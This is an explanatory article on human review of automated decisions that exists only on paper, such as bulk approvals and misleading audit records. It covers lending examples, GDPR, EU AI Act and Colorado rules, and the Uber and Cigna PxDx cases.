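# When human review of automated decisions exists only on paper: implicit overrides and misleading audit records

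## What a human-in-the-loop control is and how practice can cancel it

A human-in-the-loop control is a rule that an automated output takes effect only after a person has reviewed and approved that case. Organisations adopt such rules where software recommends decisions that affect people, such as refusing a loan or acting on a facial recognition match. The reviewer's job is to catch the system's mistakes, and often also to give the organisation a named person who can answer for the result. Lawmakers favour this arrangement. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report in *Humans in the Loop* that Ben Green has compiled more than forty policies prescribing human oversight of government algorithms.

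Such a rule can stay in the policy and in the records after people have stopped doing the review it requires. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes organisations that keep oversight in name but lose the capacity to scrutinise the machine's recommendations, for instance because reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how often this happens. A nominal control is one that exists in policy and in the records, whether or not it works in practice.

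A hypothetical consumer lender uses a model to score each loan application and recommend whether to grant or refuse it. Under the lender's policy, a qualified credit officer reviews every recommended refusal, and no refusal goes out without the officer's approval. Using AI in lending is not unusual. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), found that 54% of the financial firms it surveyed were piloting or using AI for credit risk and underwriting.

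### In, on and out of the loop

The Centre's glossary sorts systems by how much they do without a person. In "human support" systems, the AI recommends and a person decides. In-the-loop systems act but need human approval, on-the-loop systems act by themselves but a person can intervene, and out-of-the-loop systems are fully autonomous. The lender's system is somewhere between human support and in-the-loop, because the model only recommends, but the officer's job is to approve or reject what it produces. Under either description, no applicant should receive a refusal that an officer hasn't approved.

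What does make a difference is what happens when the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | What happens to a recommended refusal | If nobody touches the case |
|---|---|---|
| In-the-loop | It waits until a person has reviewed and approved it | The refusal stays unsent |
| On-the-loop | The system sends it while a person monitors and can step in | The refusal goes out |
| Out-of-the-loop | It takes effect without any person's judgement on the case | The refusal goes out |

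Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use a causal test to distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent or change one. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. They point out that an older, influential scale of automation levels treats the change from one role to the other as just another increment. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. A lender that went from "send after approval" to "send at midnight unless an officer objects" would move from level five to level six. The officers' screens might look the same, but a refusal that nobody had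 read would now reach the applicant.

A weekly review can still stop a decision if the lender holds the decision letters until the review is over. Once the letters have gone out, the review can only change how the lender treats later applicants.

Few writers use the vocabulary this strictly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) counts people who label data as humans in the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a different third position, "over the loop", for someone who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) accept that the phrase suits some contexts but say it does not suit the deployed decision systems that dominate today. They argue that indiscriminate use of the loop metaphor obscures how a decision is made and what the human involvement achieves, which lets people present systems in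 the best possible light, much as greenwashing does with environmental claims.

Crootof and colleagues explain why the phrase "human in the loop" misleads even people who use it carefully. They define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm. They deliberately don't require the individual to be effective, because laws regularly put people into automated processes without making sure that they can do the job. (Other writers count a person only if the involvement is "meaningful", and some laws have their own tests for that.) Whether a human is in the loop also depends on what counts as part of the task. If an elevator's task is to move between floors on request, no human is in the loop now that the operators have gone, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is.

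A lender could exploit the same ambiguity by counting a manager's one-time approval of the model's cut-off score as human involvement in every refusal. The manager helped decide the lending rule but took no part in refusing individual applicants. The lender's policy promises a review of every refusal, so the relevant loop is the decision on each application.

A control's description can also go out of date when someone changes the system's settings. Prove AI, a company that sells tools for auditing AI systems, gives the example of an alert queue in which software closes every alert below a risk threshold and an analyst reviews the rest. If someone raises the threshold, fewer cases reach the analyst, but the description still contains the words "human in the loop". The company has a commercial interest in the problem, but anyone with access to the settings can check for it.

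The label therefore applies to individual cases. In one month, under one policy, a lender might send some refusals that an officer had examined, some that went out automatically while an officer watched a dashboard, and some on which nobody exercised any judgement. A vendor's label for its product is weak evidence of how many cases fall into each group. Of 143 vendors that told the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance the most autonomous level their products allow, 29% gave in-the-loop, 26% on-the-loop, 24% out-of-the-loop and 21% human support. These answers describe what the products permit, which may differ from how customers use them.

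An approval that somebody clicks without looking is hard to classify. Baum and Laux class a mandatory sign-off as in-the-loop "however routine" it is, because the output cannot take effect without it. By the definitions in the table, a refusal approved this way is out-of-the-loop, because it took effect without anyone's judgement. The two positions are closer than they look, because the causal test establishes whether a sign-off is required, and Baum and Laux also hold that the person giving it needs the capacity, information and authority to make the role effective.

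### Design and operation

In auditing, a control is a step that an organisation builds into a process to prevent an unwanted outcome or detect it in time, such as requiring a second signature on large payments. The control's design specifies who performs the step, on which cases, with what information, at what point and with what power. Its operation is what people did on actual cases over a period. Auditors examine the two separately because either can fail alone. If the lender's officers saw only the model's score and never the applicant's file, the design would be bad, because even officers who followed it perfectly would catch very little. The operation would be bad if officers could open the file with one click but did not.

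Many designs for human oversight are too vague to test. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for applications built on large language models. They found that writers invoked human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. If a policy has the same gaps, an auditor has nothing to compare the staff's conduct with.

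Designs also leave open what happens when no reviewer is available. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for networks of AI agents, treats this as a failure that the policy must handle with a time limit, an alternative approver, a safe fallback or termination of the task. The choice matters because if the lender's software sends a refusal when a time limit runs out without a reviewer's decision, the gate has become a switch for every case that reaches the limit.

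### Implicit override

An implicit override is a working practice that removes human judgement from decisions while the control stays formally in force and nobody records an exception. An officer who skips one file has lapsed, but skipping files becomes an override when the team routinely does it to get through its queue. A supervisor who sets a daily quota or an engineer who changes a default can cause an override unintentionally, without thinking of the review policy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest arrangement, and one that decays into rubber-stamping as volume rises.

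The practice takes three forms:

- **Bulk approval:** one human action approves many cases without anyone examining each of them.
- **Bypass:** a decision takes effect by a route that does not pass through the review.
- **Delegation:** someone other than the qualified person whom the control names does the review.

Delegation fits the definition less neatly than the others, because the substitute may well read the file carefully. But the organisation promised the judgement of somebody qualified to disagree with the model, and delegation removes it.

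An unreviewed decision can be an explicit exception rather than an implicit override. An explicit exception is a departure from the control that someone with authority has approved and recorded as a departure. For example, if the lender's document system fails, the head of credit might sign a memo that lets refusals of small loans go out unreviewed for one week, with each case marked as unreviewed. Those applicants lose the review, just as they would if an officer had clicked through a list. But the record is accurate, a named person has taken responsibility, and the lender can find and examine the cases later.

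A reversal occurs when a reviewer rejects or changes the system's recommendation. The officer reads the file, sees that the model has counted a repaid debt as outstanding, and grants the loan. Much of the literature calls this an "override"; *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, for example, lists overriding the system's behaviour as part of human oversight. That usage can be confusing, because an officer who reverses the model is using the control, while an implicit override disables it.

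An honest mistake by a reviewer is harder to distinguish from a failure to review. An officer may open the file, check the stated income against the bank statements, think about it, and still agree with a refusal that was wrong. In that case the control operated but failed to catch the error. A colleague who approved the same refusal without reading the file would have produced the same letter and could have produced the same log entry. The two failures need different remedies, because better training or clearer information may help the officer who read the file but won't help if nobody opens it.

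### Records, paths and coverage

Telling those two officers apart requires knowing what happened between the model's recommendation and the letter. The decision path is the actual sequence of people, systems and information that produced an outcome. At the lender, it runs from the applicant's data through the model's score, the screen the officer saw, whatever the officer opened and the officer's approval of the recommendation, to the refusal. Some of these steps happen before the review. Crootof and colleagues cite a warning by Reuben Binns and Michael Veale that a rule aimed only at the final decision can miss earlier automated steps that inform or constrain what the human does. An officer who sees a summary prepared by software is judging the summary, unless the officer goes back to the documents.

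The audit record is the set of log entries, signatures and forms that an organisation keeps as evidence of what people did. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* defines the term more narrowly, separating logs, which software produces as it runs, from audit records, which come with requirements for retention, access, integrity and accountability. For a human decision, such a record would include the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any modifications. A log with only a case number, a name and a time lacks most of this. Even a complete record shows only what the system presented to the approver, and doesn't establish how much of it the approver read.

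Two measures express the gap between record and path:

- **Formal coverage** is the share of decisions that have a review entry in the audit record.
- **Effective coverage** is the share of decisions that a qualified person with power to change them examined before they took effect.

In a hypothetical batch of 100 loan refusals at another firm, every case has a review entry. A qualified officer examined 40 of them, but 10 of those only after the refusal letters had gone out. An assistant with no power to grant a loan read another 20. Someone approved the remaining 40 as a group without reading them. Formal coverage is 100%, but effective coverage is 30%, because only 30 cases had a qualified reader who could still change the outcome. Prove AI proposes a looser measure, the "coverage ratio", which is the proportion of items that a human actually reviewed. Here it would be 60%. The company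 adds that this is not a standard metric and that it knows of nobody who reports it.

One query on the log is enough to measure formal coverage, but measuring effective coverage requires evidence of how each decision was made, which a log of completed reviews may not contain.

The lender's log for one month lists 6,000 refusals recommended by the model, a review entry for each, and 6 reversals. Formal coverage is therefore 100%, and the reversal rate is one in a thousand. The same log could result from a very accurate model and officers who read every file, or from a mediocre model and officers who read almost nothing. The 5,994 entries without a reversal therefore don't prove, on their own, that officers read those files.

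## Setting the standard: what counts as a real review

The lender needs a definition of a review that doesn't depend on the log. It can derive one from a refusal that a review should stop, such as the one where the model counted a repaid debt as outstanding. To prevent that refusal, the officer has to know what a repaid debt looks like in a credit record. The officer also needs access to the record, because the score alone won't reveal the mistake, and enough time to find the entry. Finally, the officer needs the power to grant the loan, and the review has to happen before the letter goes out.

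If any one of these is missing, the wrong refusal stands. That gives five conditions, each of which an auditor can check.

| Condition | What must be true of the case | What would show that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer understands the output and can recognise a wrong one | Given old files with known errors and plenty of time, the reviewer still misses the errors |
| Information | The reviewer examined evidence other than the system's output | The reviewer approved without opening the file, or the screen has no link to it |
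| Time | The reviewer had, and spent, long enough to examine that evidence | The month's caseload leaves less time per case than a careful reading takes |
| Authority | The reviewer could change the outcome | A reversal needs a manager's consent and an approval doesn't, or the software restores the original result |
| Review before effect | Nothing had yet happened to the person when the reviewer decided | The letter's timestamp is earlier than the approval's |

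Time is the easiest condition to check, because arithmetic can show that reviewers had too little of it. If two officers each have 120 hours a month for reviews, they have 14,400 minutes for the lender's 6,000 recommended refusals, or 2.4 minutes per case. If a careful reading takes five minutes, they can examine at most 2,880 cases, so effective coverage can't exceed 48%, even if every refusal has a review entry.

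Authority is harder to judge because a reviewer can have it on paper but find it too burdensome to use. If an officer can approve a decision with one click but must fill in a form and defend the choice to a supervisor to reverse it, the officer has a good reason not to disagree.

The condition about timing depends on what counts as an effect. A refusal letter is an obvious one, but a system that freezes an account as soon as it flags possible fraud harms the customer before any reviewer opens the case. A commenter on an EU forum, in a discussion that began with Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), pointed out that nobody can reconstruct afterwards whether a decision was still reversible when the reviewer acted unless the system recorded this at the time.

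The table describes what the reviewer did as well as what the organisation provided, because an officer can have every opportunity to review a case and still click through it without examining it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists "fitting intentions" among the things an operator should have, but intentions are much harder to audit than whether someone opened the bank statements.

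The Supervisor's TechDispatch briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight differently, as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions rather than a procedural formality or symbolic gesture. Effective oversight tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The operator must have proper training and enough authority to override the system. The briefing focuses on the period before an output takes effect, when a person can still intervene.

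Improving decisions is the right aim for the control as a whole, but it's a poor test of a single review. An officer who carefully checks a correct refusal and approves it hasn't improved the decision, yet the review was real. The lender can apply the five conditions to that case and ask separately whether its reviews improve decisions overall. If they don't, the reason might be that the model rarely makes mistakes, or that it makes mistakes the officers can't see.

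### Token involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions required by a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, usually with a right to human intervention afterwards. A company that adds a human reviewer can argue that its decisions aren't solely automated and that Article 22 doesn't apply. Even a nominal review can therefore help the company avoid these rules if nobody examines it closely.

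In their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, which the European Data Protection Board later endorsed, the EU's data protection authorities warned that a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the person doing it needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people, without any actual influence on the result, doesn't count as providing oversight. The authorities also told companies to record how far people are involved and at what stage. The passage covers competence, information and authority, but does not mention time.

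The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract (C-634/21). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how it had arrived at the score, SCHUFA answered only in general terms, arguing that it merely supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency would not owe the applicant an explanation for a decision it hadn't made, and the lender couldn't give one without knowing how the score worked.

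So Article 22 can still apply to the score even if a bank employee formally makes the decision. The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly", but the German court that referred the case had found that a low enough score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The hypothetical lender's officers followed the model in 5,994 of 6,000 cases. If the lender bought its scores from an agency, it would find that figure awkward to explain without evidence of what the officers looked at besides the score.

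### The Uber cases

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined that kind of evidence in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that software only flagged suspicious activity, that staff on a specialist risk team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before anyone lost an account. A district court had accepted this explanation in 2021 and rejected the drivers' claim, but the appeal court did not accept it. Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and the court concluded that the human involvement was not much more than a purely symbolic act.

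Two people can both approve a mistake if they see the same flag and lack the knowledge or evidence to question it. The procedure Uber described was therefore not necessarily stricter than the lender's, even though it required two people to agree. The ruling is a reason to doubt that adding a second signature would fix a weak review.

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The French data protection authority's notice, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), traces the case to a 2020 complaint by a French human rights association on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily deactivated accounts on suspicion of fraud and when it temporarily or permanently deactivated them for low ratings. The conduct ran from 2018 to 2022, according to PPC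 Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Uber is appealing. It considers the fine disproportionate and maintains that people take part in these decisions today, according to Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026).

Hennis, who writes for a training company, uses the fine to argue that approving whatever the system proposes is not enough. The advice is sound, but the fine is weak support for it, because the regulator found no human involvement in those deactivations and so had no reason to assess the quality of a review. The 2023 judgment is a better precedent for a company that does have human reviewers who sign off on decisions.

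Hennis also observes that the duty under Article 22 rests on the controller, the organisation that makes the decision about the person, regardless of who built the software. A supplier's compliance documents are evidence about the tool, but they can't establish that one of the lender's officers looked at an application before refusing it.

### The UK and the EU AI Act

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When assessing this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far they relied on profiling to reach the decision. The UK now permits solely automated decisions more widely than the EU does, but still requires safeguards, including a way for people to obtain human intervention and contest the result.

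In guidance on AI and data protection written under the earlier law, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said that reviewers should check the system's recommendation and shouldn't apply it routinely. They need actual influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They must also weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all available input data and take additional factors into account. That last requirement may go further than the lender's policy. An officer who only checks whether the model read the application correctly will miss a relevant fact that the model never received, such as a new job that starts next week.

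The EU AI Act places separate duties on the provider of a high-risk system and on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This roughly follows the auditor's distinction between design and operation, except that the deployer also makes design choices. For example, a lender that gives its officers only 20 seconds per case can undermine their review even if the provider's review screen is excellent.

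The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. Remote biometric identification is an exception, since two competent people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. Elsewhere, an on-the-loop arrangement could satisfy Article 14 if it suits the risk. A lender that promises in its policy that a person will approve every refusal has therefore promised more than the Act requires, and complying with the Act wouldn't show that it had kept the promise.

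These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The GDPR applies in the meantime.

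### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's standard for review starts with what the decision-maker saw. The state's law on automated decision-making technology takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. The text enacted by the Colorado General Assembly covers employment, housing, insurance, health care and "a financial or lending service", among other fields. The Attorney General adopted rules under the law in November 2026. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that these rules expressly cover automated decisions about existing loans and debts as well as new credit.

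Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted wording of Rule 6.2 in a newsletter for recruiters. Under the rule, the state presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if it gives "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision-making process.

The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. It can show that this person:

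- made an independent review of substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct their own review;
- had expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output also helps. The list closely matches four of the five conditions, and it includes time, which is missing from both the EU authorities' 2018 passage on token involvement and Article 26(2).

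In Rule 6.3's worked example, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer can't rebut the presumption.

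It's less clear how this works for a credit officer. The hiring manager forms an opinion from interviews and samples, with the score as one more item. The credit officer starts from a recommended refusal and looks for mistakes in it. That can be a good check, but an officer who does only that considers whether the recommendation is flawed rather than whether the applicant should get credit. The wording Staney quotes leaves it unclear whether such a review is "independent". A lender would have a stronger case that it is if its officers reached a provisional view from the file before opening the score.

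The Attorney General's office changed these provisions during the year, and in August it proposed two alternative standards, each with a presumption that companies could rebut. The law blog Byte Back (2026) explained that they differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut. The August draft also presumed influence when an output constrained the available options or set a threshold, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026). Those triggers matter for cases that no reviewer sees, such as applicants whom a filter removes before a recruiter opens the list.

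If the employer loses the argument about influence, the law covers the tool, though that doesn't mean the employer discriminated or broke the law. The employer must then send a rejected candidate an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days. If the candidate asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. Staney quotes the rules as providing that AI "may not assist" in the review.

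That review on request differs from the one that rebuts the presumption. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*, the statute requires a trained person with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. That person must consider relevant primary evidence, have enough information to understand the output, and not default to it. This is a demanding standard, but the review happens after the refusal, only if the applicant asks, and only as far as is commercially reasonable. It can correct a wrong refusal, and the lender should offer it where the law requires, but it can't count towards effective coverage.

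Consumer notices create another risk for a company whose human review is nominal. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required these notices to describe accurately the role that the tool and any human reviewer played. One sample notice to a rejected applicant included the statement that an employee had reviewed the decision. If a lender puts that sentence in its standard letter and its officers approve refusals without reading them, it makes a false statement to each of those applicants.

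Enforcement may be slow to start. Staney notes that the rules were adopted but not yet final in early December, that only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and that companies get 60 days to fix a violation. A court order has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after a ruling in a case brought by the AI company xAI. According to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), the case began as a challenge to the earlier version of the law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for a narrower presumption and complained that the Attorney General's stated focus on "egregious and intentional violations" wouldn't bind future enforcement.

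California's regulations on the same technology also take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Littler, the regulations don't cover a tool if the person making the decision knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision. Littler doubts that this is practical when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs. Such an employer would do better to accept that the regulations apply than to claim a review that its staff have no time to do.

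### Who has to prove that the review was real

These regimes ask for similar things from a reviewer, but they differ in what happens when nobody can tell whether the reviewer did them.

| Regime | Question in dispute | Who needs the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Was the decision solely automated? | The organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance; a regulator that imposes a fine must establish the breach |
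| UK law | Was there meaningful human involvement? | The organisation, under a similar duty to demonstrate compliance |
| EU AI Act | Did the provider design for oversight, and did the deployer assign suitable people? | Provider and deployer must keep certain records, but a regulator has to find the failure |
| Colorado | Did the output materially influence the decision? | The deployer, once the person deciding has seen the score |

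Colorado's rule is the clearest, because a known event (someone saw the score) shifts the burden. The GDPR has no such trigger, but its general duty to demonstrate compliance can have much the same result. In the Amsterdam appeal, the drivers couldn't see how Uber's risk team worked, and Uber lost when the team's qualifications remained unclear. The AI Act is the least helpful for contesting a particular decision, since Articles 14 and 26(2) concern how an organisation sets up oversight and create no presumption about what a reviewer did on a given day.

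A lender operating under any of these laws will, in practice, need to show who the reviewer was, what they knew and what they examined, possibly years later.

### An expert who decides correctly in eight seconds

The time condition looks unfair to skilled reviewers. Suppose a credit officer with 20 years of experience opens a recommended refusal, approves it after eight seconds, and is right. The officer is competent, has the authority to grant the loan, and acted before the letter went out. Should the lender count the case as reviewed?

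An officer's decisions can be correct without any real review. If 95% of the model's recommended refusals are correct, an officer who approves all of them without looking will be right 19 times out of 20. The test is whether the officer would have noticed a wrong recommendation, which depends on the ways it could be wrong.

At 240 words a minute, a person reads 32 words in eight seconds. That's enough time to review a refusal if the lender doesn't lend to anyone under 18 and the applicant's identity document gives an age of 16, because the officer needs only one fact from one document. It isn't enough if the refusal depends on whether three months of bank statements support the stated income. The officer can't have read the statements in that time, so the review fails both the time condition and the information condition, and the refusal doesn't count as reviewed even though it was correct.

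Experts can sometimes recognise patterns without reading everything, as a chess master does when glancing at a board. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concluded that such intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular enough to learn from and the person has had long practice with good feedback. Lending partly meets these conditions, since officers find out which of the loans they granted went bad. But they rarely learn whether an applicant they refused would have repaid, so 20 years of refusals may have made an officer faster and more confident without making the refusals more accurate. The officer in this example also saw the model's recommendation first, which makes it hard to separate the officer's intuition from agreement with the model.

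For each reason for refusal, the lender could specify which evidence an officer has to examine and judge the review time against that. Eight seconds would then be acceptable for a refusal based on an age limit, but a warning sign for one based on disputed income. A fixed minimum time would work badly because it would count the sound decision about the 16-year-old as a failure, and officers could meet it by simply leaving a file open.

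A pattern across many cases is more informative than any single case. An expert who reads the files will usually take longer over complicated ones than simple ones, and will stop some wrong refusals. If an officer spends eight seconds on each of 500 files, whether they run to one page or forty, expertise is unlikely to explain the speed. The litigation over the US insurer Cigna's batch denials of medical claims raises a similar question about whether doctors reviewed the claims.

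The law would probably draw the same distinction between the cases. Colorado's wording is "the time reasonably necessary", which allows a short review of a simple question, but the deployer also needs evidence that the reviewer looked independently at substantial information. Under the EU authorities' guidelines, the reviewer should consider all the relevant data, and an officer who spends eight seconds on a case without opening the bank statements can't have done that. The lender should therefore count the age refusal towards effective coverage only if it can show that the officer opened the identity document. It should leave out the income refusal, even though both refusals were correct.

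## Bulk approval

Software can let a reviewer select a page of cases and approve them all with one click, without having to open them. That can involve even less review than the disputed refusal approved after eight seconds, which the officer had opened. In the month with 6,000 recommended refusals, the lender's officers approved 4,200 refusals in 84 batches of 50.

A batch like this comes about in a few steps, each with a sensible purpose:

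1. The system sorts cases by what it recommends, so recommended refusals end up in a queue of their own.
2. The queue groups similar cases, such as all refusals for low income, because people work faster when they don't have to switch between rules.
3. The screen shows the group as a list with a "select all" box, and one click or signature approves every case on it.
4. Managers count how many cases each reviewer clears, and reviewers find that the list is the quickest way to a good number.

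The reviewer now sees 50 rows with the same recommendation and the same reason. If the model misread one applicant's income, the reviewer would find the mistake only by opening that row, and nothing on the screen distinguishes it from the other 49.

Judging reviewers by how many cases they clear rewards those who don't read the files. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each file clears 12 an hour. If the target is 60 an hour, reviewers can't meet it without skipping the reading, even if no manager tells them to, and those who meet it look efficient. A wrong refusal mainly hurts the applicant and may never show up in the team's figures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi) recommends removing targets that discourage scrutiny, such as maximising the volume of output, and rewarding good oversight instead.

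A reviewer can also approve 50 cases one after another without reading any of them. The applicants are no better off, and none of these cases counts towards effective coverage. But the cause is different. Somebody built the batch button and could remove it, whereas a reviewer who clicks through single cases already has a screen that permits a proper review and has stopped doing one. Removing the button might only turn one click into 50 quick ones. (Nor does a batch click prove that nobody read the files, since an officer could read all 50 first and then approve them together.)

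### Cigna's PxDx system

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors were signing off such rejections in batches. The article, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, drew on internal documents and interviews with former staff, several of them anonymous.

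PxDx is short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna listed the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses, and software compared each claim with the list. If the procedure matched the diagnosis, Cigna could pay automatically. If it didn't, the software denied the claim and sent it to a medical director, a doctor employed by the company to review claims. Former employees said these doctors signed the denials electronically without seeing the patients' records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former employee said. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, told the reporters on the record that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

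According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Every month, the medical directors received a spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases each of them had handled. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If that doctor had worked eight hours a day for 40 days and done nothing else, each claim would have received nine and a half seconds. This estimate assumes that the spreadsheet counted denials, as former Cigna doctors said it did, but it doesn't depend on the 1.2-second average, which Cigna disputes. ProPublica didn't report a quota or bonus tied to the monthly totals, but a doctor who opened every file would have had a much lower total than colleagues who signed batches.

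The savings depended on processing denials cheaply. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screens and a doctor then reviews, could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying small claims was cheaper for Cigna. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If the former executives' figure was right, reviewing each of those claims the ordinary way would have cost more than it saved.

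Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read the medical record and found that the test was justified. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so a small number of successful appeals would be weak evidence that the denials were right.

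Cigna told the reporters that it was "incorrect" to describe PxDx as a way for doctors to reject claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described it as a way to speed up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. Cigna was more specific in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side of an ongoing lawsuit over the system summarised its case. It said that medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another, and said that doctors could work efficiently because the coverage policies already reflected the scientific evidence.

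In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admitted using the process to decide whether some services were medically necessary, including services for two of the plaintiffs.

Even by Cigna's account, the doctors worked mostly from the material the software had already compared. A doctor who looks at the codes and the policy can notice that the software applied the wrong policy, but not that a patient needed the test for a reason the codes leave out. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who was truly rubber-stamping the software's output would have difficulty complying with the state's law.

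### What the court has decided

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of it continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a plausible legal claim. The ruling therefore doesn't decide who is right (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025).

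According to the complaint, the patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument, holding that Cigna couldn't read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", even if the plan gave the company discretion to interpret its terms. His ruling concerned the meaning of the plan's wording. Whether Cigna's doctors did no more than push a button is still in dispute.

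The judge also reasoned that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request can't oversee the algorithm. He took the figure from the complaint, which repeats ProPublica's reporting, so the ruling doesn't independently confirm it.

| Question | Plaintiffs | Cigna | Court, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did doctors examine the claims? | They rubber-stamped batches | They reviewed codes, policy and basic claim information | Not decided |
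| Did they average 1.2 seconds? | Yes | No | Assumed for this motion only |
| Would pushing a button satisfy the plan? | No | Doctors used the process, so Cigna complied | No |
| Did PxDx handle the claims of three particular plaintiffs? | Yes | No | No |

The last row is a finding based on evidence, in Cigna's favour. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three people. The three offered no contrary evidence, so the judge dismissed their claims about PxDx. He also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits, because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The other three could continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its duties under the federal law on employee benefits, and two of them could also continue with a claim under California's unfair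 competition law.

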